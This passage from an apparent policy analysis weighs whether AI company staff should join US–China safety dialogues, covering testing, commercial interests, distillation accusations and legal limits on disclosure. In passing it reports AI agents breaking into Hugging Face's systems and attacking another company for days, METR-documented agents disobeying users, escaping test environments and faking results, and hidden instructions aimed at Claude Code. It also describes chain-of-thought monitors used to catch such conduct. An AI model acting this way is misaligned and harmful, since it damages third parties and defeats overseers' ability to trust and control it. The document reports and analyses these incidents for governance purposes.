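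Outsiders can also test released models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted in *Import AI 422* (2025) that the study covered about 20 Chinese and Western models and that its findings "rhyme with" those of Western laboratories. Singer reports him as saying that the results resembled Anthropic's, but Clark compared them with those of Western laboratories in general. Even so, he was well placed to notice any conflict between the Chinese results and what Anthropic knew privately.

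The laboratory has since tested 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Concordia AI publishes safety and capability scores for 47 models, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents disobeyed their users, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Participants in a dialogue could learn a great deal about released models from these groups without inviting company staff.

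Outside experts cannot test unreleased models without the developer's permission. One such model, an OpenAI research prototype, did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Public results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that models consistently failed hacking tasks that required long planning. Five months later, OpenAI's agents sustained an attack on another company for days, although they were newer models with far more computing power than those Liu and colleagues tested.

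The gap between what staff and outside experts know is probably wider for American companies than for Chinese ones. Six of the eight Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested were open-weight, so an American researcher could download them and run the same tests. But the researcher would not have access to a Chinese company's internal procedures or private test results. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that a Chinese research institute found high risks in some Chinese models but left the models' names out of most of its published results. Staff at those companies may well know which results are theirs.

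### Whether a measure works and what it costs

OpenAI had already built safeguards that might have prevented the break-in, but it did not use them in this test. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of as much as 100 or more. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes as it reasons, and says the current versions would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. This test favors the monitors, because OpenAI had improved them after learning what the agents did.

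A developer could explain why a company might turn off some safeguards during a test. OpenAI wanted to measure the most that its models could do, and safeguards that make a model refuse would have hidden some of that ability. Without this explanation, an outsider might conclude that companies should run every test with all the safeguards of the public product. Monitoring is easier to require because a monitor can watch a model without making it weaker. Dialogue participants who understood this difference could ask for monitoring during tests without requiring the safeguards that cause refusals.

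Company staff should also know how much time and money such a rule takes, which a professor could only estimate. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and reported "significant cost and delays", but gave no figures. In a private meeting, an employee might be able to say how many weeks the company lost or how much computing power the monitors use. Without such numbers, it is hard to tell whether a smaller developer could afford the same precautions.

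Some lessons would be easy to adopt and reveal little about how to build a stronger model. For example, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. A Chinese developer could check its own tests for impossible tasks in the same way. It could have learned this from OpenAI's August report, so a meeting would mainly let its staff hear this earlier and ask questions.

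Staff from both countries could also rehearse the same incident with a Chinese company as the victim. Hugging Face did not know for five days whose model had attacked it. A Chinese company in that position might well have suspected the US government, and Xiao warns that governments may have little time to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack. People who run these systems could say how quickly they can trace an agent and what evidence they could show the other side.

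### Taking ideas back to the company

Companies can act on a good idea without waiting for a government. After the break-in, OpenAI began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to tools. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Neither change needed a new law, so an employee could take similar rules from a dialogue back to their own company.

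There seems to be no public case of a company changing its practice because an employee attended a US–China dialogue. OpenAI's experience also suggests that employees have a less direct route to decision-makers than one might assume. Its staff saw agents misbehaving on the company's own systems in late May, but the people leading the response in July still didn't know what the misbehavior meant. A suggestion from a foreign meeting would be easier to ignore than misbehavior on the company's own systems.

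Inviting senior staff would help, since executives can order a change themselves. But a chief executive is less likely to know what one team noticed on a package store in May, so a convenor who wants both knowledge and influence may need to invite two people from the same company.

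## How do commercial interests affect what company staff say?

The employees who know most about unreleased models and the cost of safeguards also have money at stake. A dialogue on AI safety may discuss chip exports, open-weight models, licensing or a slowdown, any of which could change the value of their company's shares. This can bias what even honest employees say, because it is easier to believe that a policy is good for the world when it is also good for one's company. The other side will suspect this bias even when it is absent.

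### What the companies stand to gain or lose

Chip export controls are the clearest case of commercial interests that could affect what staff say. The US government restricts the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, which limits the computing power that Chinese companies can use. The Chinese company Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If a Moonshot engineer told a dialogue that tighter controls would destroy trust, the other participants would know that those controls could also delay each of Moonshot's major models by half a year. An American engineer who defended the controls would also have a commercial interest, because the controls hold back a competitor.

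Chinese companies have different interests in US chip sales. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a report that the US government had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Those companies would gain if the sales went ahead. Huawei makes its own AI chips and probably gains when Nvidia can't sell in China. A convenor who wants the Chinese industry's view on chips could therefore get opposite answers from Alibaba and Huawei.

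Chinese developers would lose most from limits on open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported that at one point in mid-July 2026, they made all five of the most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose between models. Cursor, an American coding company, built one of its own models on Moonshot's Kimi. Companies that sell access to closed models, as most American developers do, would face less cheap competition if governments restricted the release of weights. There is still a serious safety argument for restrictions, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

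Under a licensing system, a company would need a government's permission to train or release a powerful model. Testing and legal fees would be a small expense for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up, so a large company might gain more from reduced competition than it spent on its own licence.

If every company slowed AI development equally, the leading companies would stay ahead for longer. If only one country slowed, its companies would lose customers to the other country's. An American company therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a joint slowdown to a unilateral one, but someone who cares only about safety would have the same preference if they expected the other country to carry on when theirs slowed.

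### What the companies have said in public

On May 14, 2026, during the summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing, Anthropic published *2028*, a paper that describes two possible futures. In the good future, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the bad future, Chinese companies are only a few months behind, and authoritarian governments help set the rules. To reach the good future, Anthropic wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese access to foreign data centres, punish distillation and promote exports of American AI.

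Anthropic also supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts, but believes the prospects for such dialogue are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It argues that companies in a close race will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, which may well be true. But the policy Anthropic recommends for safety is also the one that would most hurt its Chinese competitors, so a listener can't tell from the recommendation which motive matters more. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of holding unquestioned beliefs and being unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

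In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than 50% owned by firms based in China or other places where it doesn't offer its products, wherever those companies operate. It explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help intelligence services, regardless of what their staff want. A Chinese engineer who met an Anthropic researcher in a closed meeting might reasonably wonder how much Anthropic values the engineer's personal views.

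OpenAI sounded friendlier during the same summit. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led global AI body that might include China, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. He compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear energy, and suggested linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with similar institutes abroad. Chinese companies would therefore join a system built around an agency that already tests their American rivals' models.

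The two companies' interests are closer than those proposals suggest. Both restrict access to their products in China, say that the United States must protect its lead, and want cooperation on safety, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he wanted to keep the chip controls but wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called his proposals a "Cold War playbook". Any Anthropic employee who proposed a slowdown to a Chinese audience would have to deal with that reaction first.

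For the Chinese side, chips and safety are hard to separate. The analysts at Fudan University call chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of whether each country is sincere about AI dialogue. Chinese company staff have their own reason to raise chips, and they may speak more frankly about them than officials do. Anthropic notes that executives at leading Chinese developers have said a shortage of computing power is holding them back, while Chinese officials and state media tend to call the chip controls futile. Anthropic supports the controls and so has an interest in making this observation, but the observation fits what Moonshot expects to happen to its own releases.

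### The distillation dispute

Many of the companies a convenor would want to invite are accusing each other of misconduct. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other American companies. OpenAI said it had found new methods designed to get around its defences, according to Taipei Times (2026).

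Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three companies of secretly training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is useful for training another model to reason. MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

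Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's activity to the public profiles of senior staff. An organizer who invited people from these companies could therefore seat an Anthropic employee opposite someone Anthropic identified in its investigation.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about suspected distillation. The dispute evidently didn't stop staff on both sides from contributing to the 2026 Singapore report.

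The US government took up the companies' complaint. Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote in an April memo that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued the joint advisory against six Chinese companies. The table lists the allegations against each company, as summarised in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and the company's known part in unofficial talks.

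| Company | What the US agencies allege | Known part in unofficial talks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 | None |
| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 | None |
| Alibaba | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 | Contributed to the 2026 Singapore report |
| MiniMax | Extracting reasoning and training data; trying to manipulate Claude Code with hidden instructions | None |
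| StepFun | Taking reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 | A co-founder signed the 2025 Shanghai statement |
| Zhipu | Extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 | Leaders signed the 2024 Beijing and Venice statements |

Half of the companies accused of copying American models have taken part in unofficial US–China safety dialogues. Bowman of Anthropic signed the Shanghai statement alongside StepFun's co-founder, months before StepFun allegedly began copying American models.

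The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered them. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agencies also accused Chinese companies of saving money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. None of the six companies responded to reporters' requests for comment.

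The Chinese government answered for the Chinese companies in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), in which a spokesperson said the accusations had no basis in fact or law. The spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models on a large scale. The ministry accused the United States of double standards and threatened countermeasures if it punished Chinese companies, but said China was still willing to hold talks on AI.

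The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and says American companies routinely use it on their own models. It objects to fake accounts and to customers who evade its ban on China. The ministry defended distillation in general and called such regional bans unfair, but didn't address the fake accounts. Distilling an open-weight Chinese model, which its developer has chosen to give away, is also not much like using a false name to get into a closed American one.

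Outsiders cannot easily judge the accusations against each company. Anthropic described how it traced the accounts but did not publish its records. In July, several researchers said there was no evidence for American claims that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). There is better evidence that distillation is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the output of American models (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

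The US government's Entity List restricts exports to the firms named on it. By mid-October, the government had not listed any of the accused companies for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). But it still could, so employees of those companies would have good reason to say little about how they train their models.

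The quarrel also makes it harder to discuss whether distilled models keep the original's safeguards, a safety question that matters to both countries and that researchers could test. Anthropic claims they are unlikely to. Its May paper cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The test doesn't show that distillation was the cause. A university researcher could raise the question without accusing anyone, but coming from an Anthropic employee it would sound like an accusation.

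### Do safety rules mainly help the leaders?

Some critics think warnings about AI are a way for the leading companies to protect themselves. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the US government block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture", which means an industry getting the rules it wants from the officials who are supposed to regulate it.

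China's Ministry of Commerce had made a similar charge in September, accusing the US government of "tying the interests of certain companies and capital to national security". An American employee who recommended licensing during a dialogue could therefore face the same objection from Chinese participants and the White House.

The companies deny that they want to shut out competitors. After declining to sign an industry letter on open-weight models in July 2026, Anthropic published its own position, saying it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison, 2026). Amodei's proposed law would also apply to Anthropic's own models. Anthropic has sometimes given up money for its stated principles. Its ban on Chinese-owned customers could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security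 concerns* (2025). That example is ambiguous because the ban also made it harder for potential competitors to use Claude.

The charge of regulatory capture justifies examining a proposal closely, but it is a poor reason to reject one, because a rule that helps a large company may also prevent a disaster. It would be more informative to ask employees which safety measures they support that would burden their own company more than its rivals. Employees who can't name any deserve more suspicion.

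### Can an employee disagree with the employer?

Two public statements give some idea of how freely staff speak. The first, an open letter of July 28, 2026 called "Pacing the Frontier", asks the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). A copy of the list saved that day has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

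The letter is weak evidence that staff speak independently of their companies, because so many bosses signed it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is listed near the top, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Bowman, Anthropic's participant in the International Dialogues, also signed, but he was agreeing with his boss. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories, kept their names off the list. The signatories also demand little, since they ask for tools that would make a slowdown possible but don't ask any company to slow down now.

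The second statement, from October 2025, demanded much more, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, counted six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind among the signatories, but no leaders of those companies. Nobody from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed.

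Those 15 people publicly asked governments to ban something their employers are trying to build, so employees can disagree with their companies on a central question, though very few did. At Anthropic, 533 people signed the letter that their chief executive supported and six signed the one that he didn't. Fear of the boss could explain the difference, but many employees may also think a ban is a bad idea, and the later letter came after nine more months of rapid progress and the Hugging Face break-in.

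Zhipu was the exception, since its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the call for a ban. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, as an initial signatory, and also includes researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Zhang's signature is striking because a ban would apply to his own company. But it would also stop the American companies ahead of Zhipu, so he was offering to give up less than the head of OpenAI would have been by signing.

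Employees who want to speak freely may still be influenced by their shares, their career prospects and their loyalty to the company. Someone whose savings are mostly in company shares could lose a great deal if governments adopted a rule that hurt the company, and founders usually have the most to lose. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a researcher who embarrasses one of them may later want a job at another. Many safety researchers also join a company because they think it is more careful than its rivals, and they may sincerely conclude that the world is safer if it wins. Convenors can ask participants to disclose their shareholdings, but this kind of loyalty is much harder to disclose.

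### What medical research suggests about the size of the problem

There seems to be no study of how much employment changes what experts say in AI dialogues. The best measurements of a similar effect come from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) examined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies funded by the manufacturer with studies funded in other ways.

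| Outcome | Risk ratio, company-funded against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

Company-funded studies were 34% more likely to reach conclusions that favoured the product (risk ratio 1.34). The estimate for harms is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction. Ordinary flaws in the studies didn't seem to explain the pattern, and company-funded studies more often did a good job of keeping people from knowing who received the treatment (blinding).

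A convenor can't use these numbers to decide how much to discount an OpenAI employee's opinion. A drug company can influence a study by choosing which treatment to compare its product with, or which results to publish, whereas a dialogue participant mostly gives opinions that others can challenge immediately. The sponsor of a drug trial also has an obvious preferred result, while an AI company may have interests on both sides of a question, as when a safety rule raises its costs but hurts its rivals more.

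The last row of the table is probably the most useful for a dialogue. Studies' conclusions matched their results less often when the manufacturer had funded them, which suggests that funding affects how people interpret evidence as well as the evidence itself. If the same is true of company staff, convenors should rely on them more for test results, incident details and costs than for advice on what governments should do.

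## What may company staff say to the other side?

Test results, incident details and costs are the most useful things company staff could bring to a dialogue, but also the things they are least free to share. An American employee has to consider their employment contract, trade-secret law, export rules and the Logan Act, an old law against private diplomacy. A Chinese employee also has to consider rules on state secrets. Most of these limits don't apply to public information, so the difficulties mainly concern what a company hasn't published.

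### The employer's contract

Staff at frontier AI companies normally sign a confidentiality agreement. It typically covers anything non-public that they learn at work, including unreleased models, test results and business plans, and it continues after they leave. The company enforces it by dismissing the employee or suing. The agreement still applies when staff speak in a personal capacity or under the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what.

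The company can waive its own confidentiality agreement, so its permission settles most questions about ordinary business information. US law also protects some whistleblowing. For example, a California law that took effect in January 2026 protects certain frontier company staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company. An employee who thinks the company is hiding something dangerous can legally report it through channels like these, but they do not include telling foreign experts at a Track II meeting.

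### Trade secrets and espionage

Under US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A training method could qualify, and so could a list of failed experiments, since a rival could avoid repeating them. The company can sue over a leak under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The Justice Department can prosecute under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which carries up to 10 years in prison for stealing a trade secret for commercial gain and up to 15 for stealing one to benefit a foreign government.

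In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both crimes. Ding had uploaded confidential files about Google's AI computing systems to a personal account while secretly working with companies in China. These crimes require intent, which a careless remark over dinner lacks. But a participant who deliberately reveals a secret to build trust can't claim a lack of intent, and good motives don't make the disclosure authorised. The law lets people use information that is generally known or that they work out for themselves.

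### Export rules

US export rules cover conversations as well as shipments. If an employee in San Francisco explains controlled technology to a visiting Chinese citizen, the law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export. The deemed export rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents. Explaining the technology to a Chinese participant at a meeting in Singapore is also an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the rules, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

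The main exemption is for published information, such as a paper, a public web page or a talk at an open conference. Revealing something for the first time at an invitation-only meeting doesn't count as publishing it. A company that wants its staff to discuss a test method freely can put the method online before the meeting.

Much general know-how about AI needs no licence for most recipients. But an exporter generally needs a licence to give a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List anything that the export rules cover, including unpublished technical know-how. The department listed Huawei in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025. An American engineer might therefore be free to share a tip with someone from Moonshot but need a licence to share it with someone from Zhipu at the same meeting. Zhipu was not yet on the list when scientists from Anthropic and Zhipu signed the Venice statement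 in September 2024.

### The Logan Act

The Logan Act of 1799 is less of a legal risk than its wording suggests. It forbids US citizens to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence it in a dispute with the United States, or to defeat US measures. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Only the Justice Department could bring a case, and prosecutors have obtained just two indictments, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions.

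Comparing test methods with an engineer from Alibaba is far from what the Act forbids. An American executive who privately offered a Chinese official a deal on chip controls would be closer. The more realistic danger is political. Guest and colleagues warn that officials may think participants are trying to conduct foreign policy on their behalf, and that the backlash could reduce the participants' influence. They advise facilitators to make clear that participants represent only themselves, and to keep the discussion on AI rather than wider relations between the countries. Keeping the discussion that narrow will be hard if the Chinese side wants to talk about chips.

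### What limits the Chinese side

Chinese company staff also sign confidentiality agreements, but the state secrets law can be much more dangerous for them. It covers classified information about national security and national interests, including some science and technology. State secrecy offices administer the law and decide whether something is secret when that is disputed. Giving state secrets to foreigners can be punished with life in prison, or with death in the most serious cases.

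China's legislature revised the state secrets law in February 2024, effective that May. The revision added "work secrets", which is information that state bodies and related organisations produce or obtain in their work and that isn't a state secret but could still cause some harm if leaked. An engineer whose company tests models for a ministry could easily know some. The law allows the release of information that other laws require to be public, but the engineer may not be able to tell whether an unpublished test result qualifies. A vague answer to an American's question about a government test therefore isn't necessarily evasive. People with access to state secrets also need approval to travel abroad.

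The second Chinese limit is newer and still a draft. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control catalogue. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be prohibited from export, while companies could export the other 26, classed as restricted, if they followed the rules. The ministries took comments until November 15, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement.

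A Chinese magazine article, 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives the thresholds. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that a model learns in training;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

As in the United States, technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. This helps some Chinese companies more than others. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but only Moonshot has released its model openly. A Moonshot engineer could therefore discuss much more than a Baidu engineer, although the exemption wouldn't cover training methods that Moonshot has kept private.

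According to 荣, the draft is aimed at selling technology to foreigners, licensing it for use abroad, foreign takeovers, and installing unpublished restricted models overseas. A conversation doesn't fit any of these neatly, though a detailed account of how to build a restricted system might look like a transfer of technology. The restricted list also includes using AI to find software vulnerabilities. Kimmel's former US officials expected progress on only two topics, and one was using AI to fix security holes in open-source software. The draft could make that topic harder for Chinese engineers to discuss.

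### The limits can change overnight

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order applied both inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but considered the flaw minor.

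The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered all foreign nationals everywhere. The government does not publish these letters, so an employee in a dialogue could be following a restriction that no other participant can read.

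The order also departed from the department's earlier position that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The department had taken that position in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. The letter treated remote access to a model as an export. It also appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, a category that can include the information someone needs to develop or use a product. It was therefore unclear whether Anthropic's staff could even describe to a foreigner how Fable worked.

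On June 26, the government exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement specifically included deemed exports (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

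Suppose an Anthropic researcher had planned to show Fable 5 to a Chinese professor at a workshop in San Francisco. The demonstration would have been lawful on the morning of June 12, unlawful that evening and lawful again in July, so legal advice from a month before the workshop could have been wrong by the time it took place.

In a second case, companies withheld details of their research without any published order. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and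 were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. The government asked the companies to pause the work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. The companies argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

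An employee who knew about the findings and attended a dialogue on AI and hacking in October would have had to avoid hinting at them. By December, the same employee could have confirmed that the weaknesses existed, but not said how or when the models found them. Anthropic had also recently published papers on lattice cryptography, a different branch of the subject, and its staff could discuss those with anyone. This difference creates a risk, because a Chinese cryptographer could learn something from which questions an Anthropic employee answered freely and which ones they avoided.

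### Does dialogue spread dangerous know-how?

A legal remark can still help someone build a more powerful AI system. Guest and colleagues call this capabilities diffusion and describe three harms. Companies that fear leaks to rivals may stop letting staff attend the dialogues. Faster progress at the frontier would leave less time to make the most advanced systems safe. And if more groups can build such systems, they will find it harder to all agree on safety measures, and one of them is more likely to be reckless or malicious. Guest and colleagues also acknowledge that wider access to AI could prevent a few actors from gaining too much power.

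They still think that the added effect of a dialogue is probably small. A researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference. One who thinks it should stay secret will presumably not share it at a dialogue either, and will probably be especially careful around people from a rival country. In a footnote, they allow for the exception of someone who is willing to discuss an insight but hasn't published it yet.

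This argument was more convincing for academics than for company staff even in 2023, when Guest and colleagues made it. That March, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 had withheld the model's size, design, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. At such companies, the employer decides whether an employee can publish an idea. The exception in the footnote now describes many of the people a convenor would most like to invite. They have insights they might be happy to discuss, which are unpublished only because their employer said no.

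Staff can choose to keep secrets, and the penalties for revealing them give them good reason to. But people also reveal things by accident. A rival can benefit from hearing a single sentence, such as that an expensive approach works, or that it failed and isn't worth trying. Chinese developers publish more about their leading models than American developers do, so American staff probably have more secrets to reveal.

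A two-day meeting is a slower way to acquire know-how than hiring an engineer or distilling a model. It probably adds little risk when participants discuss how to report incidents or who should approve a release. It adds much more when people who train frontier models discuss how to get the best performance out of those models, and Guest and colleagues suggest leaving such people out unless the dialogue particularly needs them.

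Guest and Williams identify a different kind of leak, in which listeners learn how strong a country's or company's AI is without learning how to build it. This can happen even when everyone discusses only safety. If listeners learn that a company has just started testing whether its models can help with biological weapons, they may infer that its newest model could. If an American spends the whole session on cyberattacks, listeners may guess that an unreleased model has become good at hacking. These guesses may be wrong, but a government could act on them anyway.

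### Which subjects are safer?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four risks of working with a rival on safety research. The work could make AI more powerful everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It could also reveal other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid that researchers find while testing whether AI could attack it, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper then considers how far each risk applies to four areas of research.

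| Area | Example | What could go wrong | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors see a data centre's security systems; a hidden backdoor lets one side fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols and best practices | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A country or company promotes standards that favour its own products | Less challenging |
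| Infrastructure | Sharing computers for safety research | A partner uses them to build something harmful | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The tests reveal secrets, or ways to get more out of a model | More challenging |

Protocols are relatively safe to discuss because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification can also be safe, because it checks a claim that someone has already made and needn't uncover anything new. Bucknall and colleagues compare such verification with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory using certified sensors with capped resolution.

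Evaluations are riskier partly because testers try to find the most a model can do. Researchers discovered that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A tester who shares a trick like that also shares a way to make models more useful. But the risk varies a lot within each area. For example, testing whether a model produces false or biased content reveals much less than testing whether it can hack.

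The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they did not weigh the benefits of cooperation against the risks. All of them worked at Western universities and research groups, so a Chinese team might have worried about different secrets. They also had joint research in mind, which usually requires people to share more than a conversation does. Company staff have the most inside knowledge about testing unreleased models, which is one of the two areas where Bucknall and colleagues see more risk. Protocols are a better topic for them, because they can explain how an incident report or a release decision works without describing the model.

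### Sorting eight pieces of information

In this hypothetical case, a safety researcher from an American frontier company is going to a closed meeting in Singapore, where some of the Chinese participants work for rival developers. The list below sorts eight things the researcher knows that might come up. No government publishes such a list, so the sorting is a judgement based on the limits above, and a company lawyer might be stricter.

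| Information | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A test score from a published system card | Free to say | It is already public, so neither the contract nor the export rules restrict it |
| A personal opinion that outsiders should audit models before release | Free to say | It reveals no company information, as long as the researcher doesn't present it as the company's policy |
| Which executive can stop a release, if the company hasn't published this | Needs clearance | It is confidential, but it gives a rival little technical help |
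| How many weeks a safeguard delayed a product | Needs clearance | It is commercially sensitive, and competition law may restrict sharing it with rivals |
| A near miss in an internal test, since fixed | Needs clearance | The lesson may be worth sharing, but the details could reveal what the model can do |
| An unreleased model's score on a hacking test | Must not be said | It reveals the level of a capability that the government may want to keep secret |
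| The prompts and tools that made a model best at hacking | Must not be said | They could make a rival's model more dangerous, and may need an export licence |
| A weakness in a safeguard that nobody outside the company knows about | Must not be said | Anyone who hears of it could use it before the company fixes it |

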